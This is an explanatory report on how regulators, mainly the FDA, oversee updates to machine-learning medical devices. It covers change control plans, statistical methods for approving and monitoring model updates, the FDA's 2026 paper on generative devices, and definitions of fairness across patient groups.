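A plan has to state whether people or software will implement each change. Under the FDA's definition, an update is manual if it involves any human input, action, review or decision. If software retrains the sepsis model overnight and an engineer approves the result in the morning, the update counts as manual.

The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but does not promise to accept them. In its guidance, it describes such devices as more complex and refers to the product's benefits and risks, the proposed changes and the agency's experience with similar plans. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries, or guardrails, on what the software may do, because these would help its review. With automatic updates, the reviewer has to judge in advance how far the software could go before anyone intervened, whereas with manual updates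 a person can notice that a new version is behaving strangely even though it has passed its tests.

For the sepsis model, one guardrail might let the software move the alarm threshold only between 15% and 25%. Another might stop it from releasing a version that changes the alarms for more than a small share of patients in a fixed set of test records. A reviewer would learn less from guardrails on the parameters themselves if the model were a large neural network. The FDA does not prescribe any particular form and advises companies to discuss automatic updates with it before filing.

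The manufacturer also states whether a change will be global (the same on every device) or local (different between hospitals or even between patients). A local change needs a stated reason, such as an unusual mix of patients. Retraining at each hospital, as with version 2 of the Epic model, is a local change. It can improve accuracy, but it creates more versions to test, and the labelling has to describe the version each hospital has.

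Finally, the plan states how often updates are expected. The FDA's guidance describes a range from updates once a year or less, which leave a device "primarily 'locked'", to continuous change as the device adapts to new data.

### The limits set by intended use

A plan cannot change a device's intended use, and it generally must also stay within the indications for use, which specify the disease or condition and the patients the device is meant for. Sepsis models for adults and for children have the same broad purpose but different indications. The FDA believes it could rarely judge in advance whether a device would stay safe after a change of indications. It allows some exceptions, such as specifying that a device also works with an additional component.

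These limits apply no matter how good the new version is. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains a program that helps staff take ultrasound images of the shoulder. The device already covers children, and the new version works better for some of them. The company wants to advertise the improvement, but its plan did not list that change, so it needs a new submission. It could have avoided this by planning for those children at the start, if it had known it would obtain the data.

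### Following a change through the flowchart

Under the FDA's flowchart, the manufacturer first checks whether the description of modifications lists the change. If it does, the manufacturer checks whether it has followed the methods and met the specifications in the protocol. If so, it documents the change in its quality system and releases it. If either check fails, the manufacturer follows the FDA's ordinary rules for modified devices, which usually lead to a new submission.

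One of the six examples in Appendix B of the guidance is a program that analyses images of skin lesions to help a primary care provider make a diagnosis. The manufacturer validated it with one camera. The manufacturer's plan allows use on other phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, if the program reaches a set level of performance on them.

The manufacturer now wants to add two smartphones. The description lists this kind of change, so the answer to the first question is yes. The manufacturer tests the program on images from both phones using the protocol's method and finds performance statistically equivalent to the baseline, so the answer to the second question is also yes. It then updates the labelling, tells users which phones are compatible and records the change, without making a new submission to the FDA.

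Next the manufacturer wants to use a thermographic camera, which records heat instead of visible light. The plan covers only ordinary cameras, so the usual rules apply. Under those rules, the manufacturer must file a new submission before selling the modified device, because the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A version that patients would use themselves also needs a new submission, even if the program inside is identical, because a patient may misread or act on a result in ways that the original risk assessment did not consider.

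A listed change can also fail at the second step. In another example, a manufacturer has software that recommends ventilator settings and plans to retrain it at individual sites for patients with a particular condition. The manufacturer collects the data but finds that it has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer in each case) from the one in its protocol. Even if the new standard is better, the company needs a new submission, because the FDA agreed to the test described in the protocol.

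| Device in the FDA's other examples | Change inside the plan | Change outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| X-ray software that flags misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |
| Cancer imaging system sold with a drug | Faster detection without falling below set accuracy levels | New patient population, or a different dose of the drug |

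In the feeding-tube example, the product's measured accuracy counts for little at the first step. The new function detects collapsed lungs with the same sensitivity and specificity that the existing function has for misplaced tubes, and the company trained both on the same images. But the FDA has not considered what happens if the software misses a collapsed lung.

### When a manufacturer does not follow its plan

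A company that releases a significant change outside its plan without a new submission is selling a version that the FDA never authorised. The FDA warns that deviating from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". A device is legally adulterated if it lacks a premarket approval that it needs, even if it contains nothing harmful, and misbranded if the company has not given the FDA a notification that the law requires. Federal law prohibits shipping such a device across state lines, and the FDA can seek a seizure or a court injunction.

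The guidance defines a deviation as any case in which the company does not or cannot follow the plan, and it gives failure to meet a performance criterion as an example. If a retrained model fails its test, a company that records the failure and withholds the update has probably not deviated, because the protocol should instruct it to take those steps. Read literally, however, the example could count the failed test itself as a deviation. A company also does not deviate if it does not make a planned change or files a new submission for it instead.

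A manufacturer generally has to make a submission to change the plan itself, too, and wait for the FDA to review it. The FDA accepts a shorter form, the special 510(k), in some cases where the company is altering its own device and good methods exist for evaluating the change. The agency then concentrates on what is new.

### The August 2025 reissue

The current text is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency lists as final. It seems to differ little in substance from the December 2024 version. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary for its clients, lists the same three parts and four protocol elements, and places the flowchart and six examples on the same pages as before.

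The FDA Group (2025), in the trade newsletter *RA/QA News Roll*, reports that the FDA removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The December text had several. It took its definitions of AI and machine learning from an executive order of October 2023, and it described itself as promoting the principles of the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The newsletter covers the change in one line, so smaller edits may have gone unreported. At least one seems to have been made earlier, since a transcript of the December text in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) has "gender" where the FDA's own file has "sex". These edits don't change how a manufacturer writes or uses a plan, and Brown and Szewczyk still list unintended bias among the risks to assess.

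### How many devices have plans

The 43 plans that RAPS reported amount to about 5% of the AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025. Medtech Insight's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* gives a higher figure of about 107 devices, dating from around mid-2025. The counts probably differ because Section 515C is also open to devices without AI, which the larger figure appears to include. The example given with that figure is PathAI's AISight Dx, a system for managing digital pathology images.

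Neither count shows what the plans allow. The number that permit retraining would be useful, since a plan that only adds compatible scanners does nothing about drift. The FDA recommends that companies describe their planned changes, test methods and performance requirements in each device's public summary, leaving out trade secrets. A researcher could therefore classify the plans from these summaries, to the extent that companies have followed the recommendation. The condition on the dosing logic in UpDoc's summary shows how restrictive a plan can be.

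Use of the plans may be low because many manufacturers do not expect to change their models, or find filing a new 510(k) easier than predicting their own development work. Some devices in the count also came to market before the final guidance existed. The figures do not distinguish between these explanations, so they are weak evidence about whether plans are too narrow.

### Equivalents in other countries

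The EU's AI Act has a comparable provision, but it solves only part of a manufacturer's problem. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), as adopted in 2024, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment, so a planned manual retraining should qualify too. Another article requires developers of systems that keep learning to address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, an item missing from the FDA's list of questions.

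The device regulations contain no matching exemption. If a notified body has individually certified a device's technical file, the manufacturer needs that body's approval for any change that could affect safety or performance. "Significant change" also has another meaning for older devices still on sale under transitional rules, which can lose that protection if their design or intended purpose changes significantly. A manufacturer could retrain its sepsis model exactly as planned, have nothing further to do under the AI Act, and still have to wait for approval under device law. The same notified body may handle both, which would reduce the paperwork, but the AI Act exemption does not require it to approve the change under device law. Article 43(4) will matter to most medical devices only once the high-risk duties apply, in August 2028.

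Canada's approach is closer to that of the United States. Health Canada's guidance on machine-learning devices, published in February 2025, lets a manufacturer include a plan for future changes in its licence application. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying to amend the licence, which would otherwise be required for significant changes to higher-risk devices. Japan has had a similar scheme, IDATEN, since 2020. The regulator confirms a plan for future improvements in advance, and the manufacturer later notifies it of each change instead of seeking a new approval. IDATEN is compatible with Japan's preference for approving locked versions, because a plan can cover the change from one locked version to the next.

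The AI Standards Hub's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* records five principles for such plans, which the UK's MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada set out jointly in October 2023. Under these principles, a plan should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and written with the device's whole life in mind. The principles are recommendations and do not by themselves release a British manufacturer from any duty under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002.

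In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a common text, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). It gives regulators principles for writing their own rules and lists the main elements of a manufacturer's plan, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. It covers software but not other devices, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The FDA instead has one guidance document for AI and another for everything else, including software without AI. When the forum's draft appeared, McCarty (2025) called the overlap awkward in *FDA, IMDRF at loggerheads over scope of PCCP guidances*. The overlap should not trouble companies much if the required contents are alike, but the common text binds nobody until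 national regulators adopt it.

### Whether a plan can cover continuous learning

The main objection to these plans is that they suit a model that changes occasionally but hardly fit one that learns continuously. A manufacturer has to list specific changes and test each one, whereas a continuously learning model is valuable partly because it may pick up patterns that nobody listed. In early 2020 no plan could have described what a sepsis model should learn about COVID-19, and the ventilator example suggests that even a sensible change of method during an emergency would have required the company to go back to the FDA. Babic and colleagues preferred continuous monitoring to advance plans for much the same reason.

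Frequent updates are also hard to test. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points, a developer would need around 370 sepsis cases, or a little over a month of patients at Michigan's rate. If the model updated every night, the developer could not collect that many new cases at one hospital for each version. The developer would have to reuse old test data, which brings back the problem of gradually fitting the model to the test, or use data from many more hospitals, which would be weaker evidence of its performance at this one.

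The FDA's guidance expressly allows automatic and continuous updates. With guardrails, the agency would approve a range of behaviour and a procedure for staying inside it, without reviewing each version. This approach works well for modest learning. If the sepsis software may only move its alarm threshold between 15% and 25%, a company can test the whole range before sale. The approach works much less well for a network whose every weight can change, because no one can test all the versions it might become.

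The stronger reply is that most models may not need continuous learning. In the hospital admissions simulation, updating more than twice a year brought no benefit, and a plan can easily cover two updates a year. The simulation tested only one model predicting one outcome, and a sudden change in patients would favour faster updates. Even so, those who want nightly learning should have to show a benefit large enough to justify using versions that nobody has properly tested.

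The FDA had authorised no adaptive device by November 2024, according to Paulsen's statement to its advisory committee that month. The public record since then contains no clear example of a plan under which a model is retrained and released automatically. It is therefore unknown what guardrails the agency would accept, or whether any company has proposed any without success.

Generative devices, on which the FDA sought comment in August 2026, raise a further problem even when they do not learn in use. If a manufacturer licenses its language model from a supplier, the supplier may change the model in ways the manufacturer cannot list in advance. The manufacturer could keep one fixed version if the supplier agrees to maintain it. Otherwise, the plan would need a rule for testing or refusing the supplier's changes.

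## Testing each update and watching performance afterwards

A model can get worse even if its change plan requires every update to pass a test, because the test usually allows the new version to be slightly worse than the old one on some measure. Statisticians call this permitted loss a non-inferiority margin. Tests include a margin because no finite set of patients can prove that two versions are exactly equal, and because a manufacturer may reasonably give up a little sensitivity for fewer false alarms.

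Suppose the sepsis model catches 80% of cases and the margin is 2 percentage points. If every update lowers that rate by the full margin, version 2 catches 78%, version 3 catches 76%, and after five updates the model catches only 70%, even though every update passed its test.

Repeated testing creates a separate problem, because each unacceptable version tested is another chance to approve one by mistake. If a test wrongly approves an unacceptable version 5% of the time, and a company submits 20 versions that are all unacceptable, the chance of rejecting all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, assuming the tests are independent. The chance of approving at least one is therefore 64%. That is close to a worst case. The chance drops to 40% if only ten of the 20 versions are unacceptable, and drops further if the test results tend to agree. But a company that updates every quarter reaches 20 tests in five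 years, and one that updates every night reaches 20 in under three weeks.

### Bio-creep in simulation

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) called this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may only have to be nearly as good as the last one. They simulated a manufacturer that kept proposing new versions of a yes-or-no classifier, and compared automatic policies for approving them. A new version was acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity were each no more than 5 points below the comparison version's, and at least one was higher.

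In one simulation, the proposals got worse over 200 rounds. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The measure that fell alternated from one update to the next, so any two consecutive updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A company could propose such updates in good faith, for instance when moving to a cheaper model that needs fewer inputs. In another simulation, lasting 100 rounds, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

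| Policy | Each new version must be acceptable compared with | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing (every update approved) | Not reported | 71.1% |
| Reset | The version now in use | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every version approved so far, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

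Under the Reset policy, the manufacturer in the first simulation got about nine updates approved and lost 7 points of sensitivity. The Baseline policy, which compares each proposal with the original, prevented nearly all of that loss. It worked badly in the second simulation because the original caught only 70% of cases, so a model that had improved to 80% could lose most of that gain and still pass the comparison. The manufacturer there got about 42 updates approved under the Baseline policy, many of them worse than versions already approved. A fixed comparison therefore protects the performance that the regulator first reviewed, but not later gains. This is a good reason to compare each update with both the original and the latest version, as the FDA recommends for the modification protocol.

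The cautious policies delay improvements. In a third simulation, the manufacturer retrained a model on growing data, starting from a sensitivity of 57%. The final versions had nearly the same sensitivity under the Blind and BAC policies (95.8% and 95.2%), but the average over all 40 rounds was 92% under Blind and 83% under BAC. Blind approval does well when nearly every proposed update is an improvement, which a regulator can't assume.

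### An error budget for all updates

The simplest way to control false approvals is the Bonferroni correction, which divides one error rate equally among all the planned tests. If the total error rate is α and there are m tests, each test uses a threshold of α/m. For 20 updates and a total of 5%, each test uses a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the chance of any false approval is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

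A one-sided test at the stricter significance threshold of 0.0025 needs a little over twice as many patients as one at 0.05 to detect the same improvement with 80% power. The correction also requires knowing the number of updates in advance, but a device may stay on sale indefinitely.

The BAC policy, short for bad approval count, uses a rolling budget instead. If aᵢ is the error rate spent on update i, the rule is that the sum over the most recent W rounds stays within the total:

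a₁ + a₂ + … + a_W ≤ α

Feng and colleagues set α at 0.2 and W at 15, which allows about 0.013 per update if the company divides α evenly. As old tests leave the window, the company can reuse their share. The guarantee limits the expected number of bad approvals in a window to 0.2, and a window lasts nearly four years for a company with quarterly updates. An endless window would give stronger protection, but the company would eventually use up α and no further update could pass.

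The other policy, BABR, enlarges the budget when the manufacturer proves an improvement. The budget becomes α × (1 + B), where B is the number of times in the window that the manufacturer has proved a version superior to the previous benchmark. One proven improvement doubles the budget from 0.2 to 0.4. The manufacturer can't inflate B by alternating between two similar models, because each benchmark has to beat the last.

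*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that these guarantees hold only if the data come from one unchanging distribution. Bio-creep is harder to control when the patient population changes. In simulations where the ranking of versions changed over time, the BAC policy averaged a sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for keeping the original version. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggested that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. That seems sensible for a sepsis model too, since a budget can limit unlucky approvals but can't detect a change in the hospital's patients.

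### Reusing one set of test patients

The calculations above assume fresh data for each test. Labelled medical records are expensive, so a developer will want to reuse the same test patients, and may gradually fit the model to them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which had four FDA scientists among its six authors, measured this risk in a simulation. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The simulated developer made 50 small changes, tested each on the same 100 records at a 10% error rate, and kept changing the model in any direction that had passed.

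In 75% of runs, the developer got at least one inferior version approved. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. With fifty independent tests, the developer would have got at least one inferior version approved in more than 99% of runs. The 75% figure is probably lower because the versions were similar to one another.

The paper's remedy begins by telling the developer only whether each version passed. A developer who sees exact scores can learn a lot about the test patients, but a pass or a fail reveals a single bit. Even so, the second proposal may depend on the first result, the third on the first two, and so on. With T updates there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2ᵀ − 1 possible tests, although the developer will carry out only T of them. A Bonferroni correction has to cover them all:

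threshold = α / (2ᵀ − 1)

This divides the allowed error rate by 31 for five updates and by 32,767 for 15. With 15 updates, a total error rate of 10% leaves a threshold of about 0.000003, which few genuine improvements could meet on a test set of realistic size.

Recycling recovers some of that lost power. When a version passes its test, the share of the error rate assigned to that test moves to later tests. If the version fails, the share doesn't move. If test j has weight wⱼ and transfers a fraction g of it to test k, the new weight of test k is wₖ + g × wⱼ. Suppose three updates are fixed in advance and a total error rate of 0.06 is split equally among them. The first update has to meet a threshold of 0.02. If it passes and its whole share moves to the second, the second threshold becomes 0.04. If the second also passes and transfers its whole share, the third is tested at the full 0.06.

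The best-performing method also requires developers to write down in advance exactly how they would update the model if they ignored the test results. Versions that stay close to this procedure need a smaller correction. In a simulation with 800 test records and 15 tests, mostly of real improvements, the plain Bonferroni method approved two versions on average. Recycling raised that to 4.5, and adding the written procedure raised it to 5.5. The final AUROC was about 0.80 with the best method and 0.75 with the plain one.

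Feng and colleagues then tried the methods on real intensive-care records, using a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. They trained the first version on only 40 admissions and tested 15 updates on the same 500 admissions. To pass, an update had to raise the AUROC and keep the average predicted risk within 5 points of the actual rate. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but the differences between them were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

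Telling engineers only whether a model passed or failed makes their work harder, because they learn from seeing which patients it got wrong. The FDA's guidance also allows companies to investigate a failed test, which is hard to do without looking at the details. A company could keep two test sets, one that engineers can study freely and one that an independent group withholds from them. Both sets eventually become less useful, because results on patients from 2024 are a poor guide to performance on patients in 2028 if medical practice has changed.

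### Catching a decline after release

A version already in use may stop working on current patients, for example because of drift. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that in 2025 the FDA noted that users' behaviour can also affect performance.

A hospital could check sensitivity once a month and react if it looks low, but small samples vary a lot by chance. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time so that a modest but persistent decline becomes visible. For each batch of patients the calculation is:

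Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of missed cases in the batch, and k is an allowance halfway between the normal number and a worrying one. The sum S never goes below zero, so a long good period can't offset a later bad one. An alarm sounds when S passes a limit h.

For example, a sepsis model that normally catches 60% of cases should miss about 8 in a batch of 20. The hospital would worry about 12 misses, so it sets k at 10, midway between 8 and 12, and h at 5.

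| Batch of 20 cases | Missed | Missed − 10 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 11 | +1 | 4 |
| 7 | 13 | +3 | 7 (alarm) |

No single batch here is extreme. A chart that tested each batch separately, with the usual limit of three standard deviations, would signal only at 15 misses. At Michigan's rate of about 11 sepsis cases a day, the seven batches take roughly 13 days. With these settings, a model with no drop in performance would set off a false alarm about once every 430 batches, or a little over two years, while a drop in sensitivity to 40% would trigger an alarm after three or four batches. A lower limit would catch declines sooner but produce more false alarms, so the hospital has to decide how much investigation it can handle.

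### Late, missing and altered outcomes

The chart works only if someone knows which patients had sepsis. Reviewers may not settle that until after discharge, in which case the 13-day detection time starts when the labels arrive, not when performance declines. For other devices, outcomes take far longer to arrive. Feng, Emerson and Simon mention a blood test for cancer whose developer compares it with doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. A company that updated such a test every quarter would release ten new versions before the first one had a complete set of outcomes.

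If doctors order sepsis tests mainly for patients with an alarm, most of the sepsis cases the model misses will never be labelled, and its measured sensitivity will be higher than its true sensitivity. Reviewing a random sample of patients who had no alarm would correct this, but reviewers would have to read many uneventful charts.

Treatment distorts measured performance in the opposite direction, because preventing sepsis makes a correct alarm look false. In the earlier example of early antibiotics, a CUSUM on false alarms would signal within days of the model going live. The hospital could avoid this initial jump by setting the baseline from the first months of use instead of from old records, but the chart would still move whenever doctors became quicker or slower to respond.

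Staff can monitor the inputs without waiting for outcomes. Software can compare this week's ages, lactate values and missing blood counts with a reference period, and it will detect a new laboratory analyser the same day. But inputs can change without harming accuracy, and a disease can start to behave differently while the inputs look normal. Staff can best use input checks to decide where to look, and someone still has to examine outcomes in a sample of patients.

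### When to restore the previous version

An alarm from the chart may have a cause other than the latest update. If the model is worse because the patients have changed, the previous version may be worse still. The most useful evidence comes from running the previous version silently on the same patients. If it does clearly better, the hospital should restore it. If both versions have declined, it is better to retrain the model, change the threshold or switch off the alerts, as Michigan did early in the pandemic.

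Even that comparison is biased against the new version, because doctors act only on its alarms. Suppose the new version alone flags ten patients who are heading for sepsis, and the old version, running silently, alone flags another ten. Doctors see the new version's alarms and prevent sepsis in six of its ten patients. The records then show four correct warnings for the new version and ten for the old one, although the two were equally good. A manufacturer should therefore allow for the effect of treatment when setting the margin for reversing an update, or have clinicians judge the disputed cases without knowing which version flagged them.

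Some faults justify reversing an update without statistical analysis. If an update reads a laboratory result in the wrong units, staff should restore the old version at once and investigate afterwards. For slower declines in performance, the plan should include criteria for reversal before release, because a company that has just announced an improvement has a motive to wait for more data. Reversal also has to be technically possible, and it may not be if an outside supplier controls the model and has retired the older version.

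### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative devices

The tests and monitoring described so far depend on outputs being either right or wrong, but a patient's question to a conversational device may have no single correct answer. The FDA's 30-page discussion paper of 18 August 2026 covers how to test and monitor such devices and includes 26 questions for the public. It sets no requirements, and the FDA states that the paper does not settle whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

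The FDA would first rate each function on two scales: how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives the agency's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising a patient on an insulin dose ranks high, although both only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not lower its rank. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not link positions on these scales to device classes I to III or to particular amounts of evidence.

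Testing would start with competency benchmarks, large sets of standard tasks that the manufacturer runs without patients. The FDA proposes ten elements and would choose among them according to the device:

| Group | What the benchmarks would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the intended scope; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations such as doses; communication |
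| Generalisability | Consistency across repeated runs and rewording; performance in different groups of patients |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using other software safely when the device acts in several steps |

The tests apply to the finished device, not the language model inside it. They can penalise excessive caution as well as false reassurance, so a device fails if it sends everyone to the emergency department or if it reassures a patient having a heart attack. Another language model may grade the answers if it is independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the device's model.

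The manufacturer would then seek clinical confirmation. It might run the device on past patients' questions or use shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a live clinic but nobody sees its output. It could also have trained actors play patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective study. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not expect a prospective study in every case.

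The FDA is considering three kinds of post-release monitoring. In repeat benchmarking, the manufacturer reruns the original tests and compares the scores with those from before release. In clinician sampling, independent clinicians read a sample of real conversations. The third kind is monitoring for drift. The agency also asks whether supervisory software could do some of this work.

Repeated benchmarking brings back the test-reuse problem. A public benchmark may end up in the training data of the next language model, which then scores well because it has already seen the answers. The FDA recognises this risk, as well as the risk that benchmarks become too easy or do not represent real patients. Keeping some questions secret would help if the group holding them reported only whether a model passed or failed.

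Having clinicians review a sample of conversations measures the device in actual use but often misses rare errors. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous answer, a monthly sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including at least one. Clinicians would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A device with 100,000 conversations a month would give about 100 dangerous answers in that time. Reviewers could improve their odds by oversampling conversations about chest pain or drug doses, as long as they also kept a random sample to estimate the overall rate.

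### Changes made by a model supplier

A manufacturer that licenses its language model from a supplier also has to watch for the supplier's changes to it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the model may influence what the device refuses to answer and how it formats its output.

The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. In 2024, Innolitics proposed repeating a performance test every night. This would catch an abrupt change quickly, but 365 tests a year at a 5% error rate would produce about 18 false alarms even if the model never changed. Nightly testing therefore needs an error budget or a CUSUM, just as testing a series of updates does.

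Once a manufacturer detects a change, its duties could range from recording it in the quality system to waiting for FDA authorisation, with a predetermined change control plan as one option in between. The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, through which a supplier would confidentially give the agency details of its model, including any commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. The FDA concedes that suppliers have little incentive to disclose. A large supplier earns most of its money elsewhere, so a manufacturer may find a contract that guarantees notice and a fixed version more useful than the file.

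### Trading early evidence for later monitoring

The paper's most consequential proposal is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in exchange for relying more on monitoring after release. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells the engineering work such monitoring would require, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release examines one version on one population, costs money before the company has any revenue, and can't reveal every failure in advance, while monitoring would give the FDA more evidence for less money.

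The argument is good for errors that are common, quickly noticed and reversible. If a device often misunderstands a regional accent, a few weeks of sampling will reveal the problem and an update can fix it. The argument is much weaker for rare, severe errors, as the sampling figures show, because patients are harmed while the evidence accumulates. The FDA could accept the trade-off for functions that are low-risk on its own grid and still require full evidence for insulin advice.

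Lenz thinks the proposed controls after release may need new legal powers, while testing before release appears to fit existing processes. If so, the FDA could give up evidence it can demand now in exchange for monitoring it might struggle to enforce. She adds that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data from after release to fill some gaps, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

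Lenz also criticizes the FDA for not discussing how to write design requirements for devices whose software gives varied outputs. A test's pass mark should come from those requirements. Without them, a company could repeat its benchmark every week and still not know what score is safe enough.

### The disagreement in the comments

The FDA had received more than 500 comments with competing advice by the time RAPS's *GenAI* reported on the consultation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the idea of competency. It wants companies to prove performance on specific tasks within the intended use, because a "competent" device might seem to have general abilities that nobody tested. The FDA would also choose benchmarks according to intended use, so the two positions are closer than they sound, but the label could mislead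 patients. The Chamber also opposes treating patient-facing functions as automatically riskier, and warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead companies to design around them.

Provider groups are more concerned with who does the work. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, since developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. An earlier consultation on AI monitoring drew more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reported that patients asked for stronger reporting after release, while device industry groups opposed universal requirements. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, those groups argue that the quality system rule is sufficient. The American Hospital Association wanted the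 FDA to update its adverse event reporting to capture problems such as unstable algorithms, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital can monitor a device alone. The manufacturer knows when the model changed and can compare many hospitals, but the hospital has the data on patient outcomes and knows whether doctors acted on an alert. Making manufacturers responsible for monitoring is reasonable if hospitals agree to share enough data for it.

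Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. US states license doctors, so a federal test modelled on medical training may lead to a dispute over what counts as a device and what counts as medical practice.

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA intends the consultation to inform future guidance, but guidance in fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027) is far from certain. Covington warned in August that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA followed its 2019 discussion paper on adaptive software with an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. But it authorised its first change plans in 2020, before Congress or any guidance had provided for them. Manufacturers of generative devices may likewise learn from individual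 authorisations what monitoring the FDA will accept, before the agency publishes guidance on it.

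## Measuring fairness between groups of patients

An update can make a model more accurate overall but worse for a minority of patients. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year, 900 White and 100 Black, and its model catches 80% of the cases in each group. A new version catches 84% of cases among White patients but only 60% among Black patients. It catches 816 cases in all, 16 more than the old version, so it would pass a test of overall sensitivity. The manufacturer can find the loss only by measuring subgroup performance, meaning accuracy calculated separately for each group. The manufacturer also has to decide which measure should be equal across groups, because a model usually can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

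### Five definitions

The variable D is 1 if the sepsis model sounds an alarm, Y is 1 if the patient develops sepsis, and G is the patient's group. The probability of an alarm for a patient in group a is then P(D = 1 | G = a).

Demographic parity means that the alarm sounds equally often in both groups, whoever is ill:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

Equal opportunity means equal sensitivity. A patient who is heading for sepsis has the same chance of a warning in either group:

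P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

Equalised odds adds an equal false-positive rate, so that a patient who is not heading for sepsis also has the same chance of a false alarm:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

Predictive parity means equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct. A nurse can then trust an alarm equally for either group:

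P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

Calibration within groups concerns the predicted risk R, before anyone sets an alarm threshold. For every value r, a patient with a predicted risk of r really has that risk:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = b) = r

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity to replace demographic parity, which they considered seriously flawed. Even a perfect test violates demographic parity if one group has more disease than the other. A bad test can satisfy it by flagging the right patients in one group and the same proportion of patients at random in the other.

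Suppose that 10% of younger patients and 30% of older patients develop sepsis, and that the model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups.

| Per 1,000 patients | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 100 | 300 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 270 |
| False alarms | 90 | 70 |
| Patients with an alarm | 18% | 34% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| PPV | 50% | 79% |

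The model satisfies equalised odds, and therefore equal opportunity, but not demographic parity or predictive parity. Half the alarms for younger patients are false, compared with about a fifth for older ones. If the screen showed the same risk for every alarm, the average of 69% would be too high for younger patients and too low for older ones, so the model would also fail calibration within groups.

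### Why the definitions conflict

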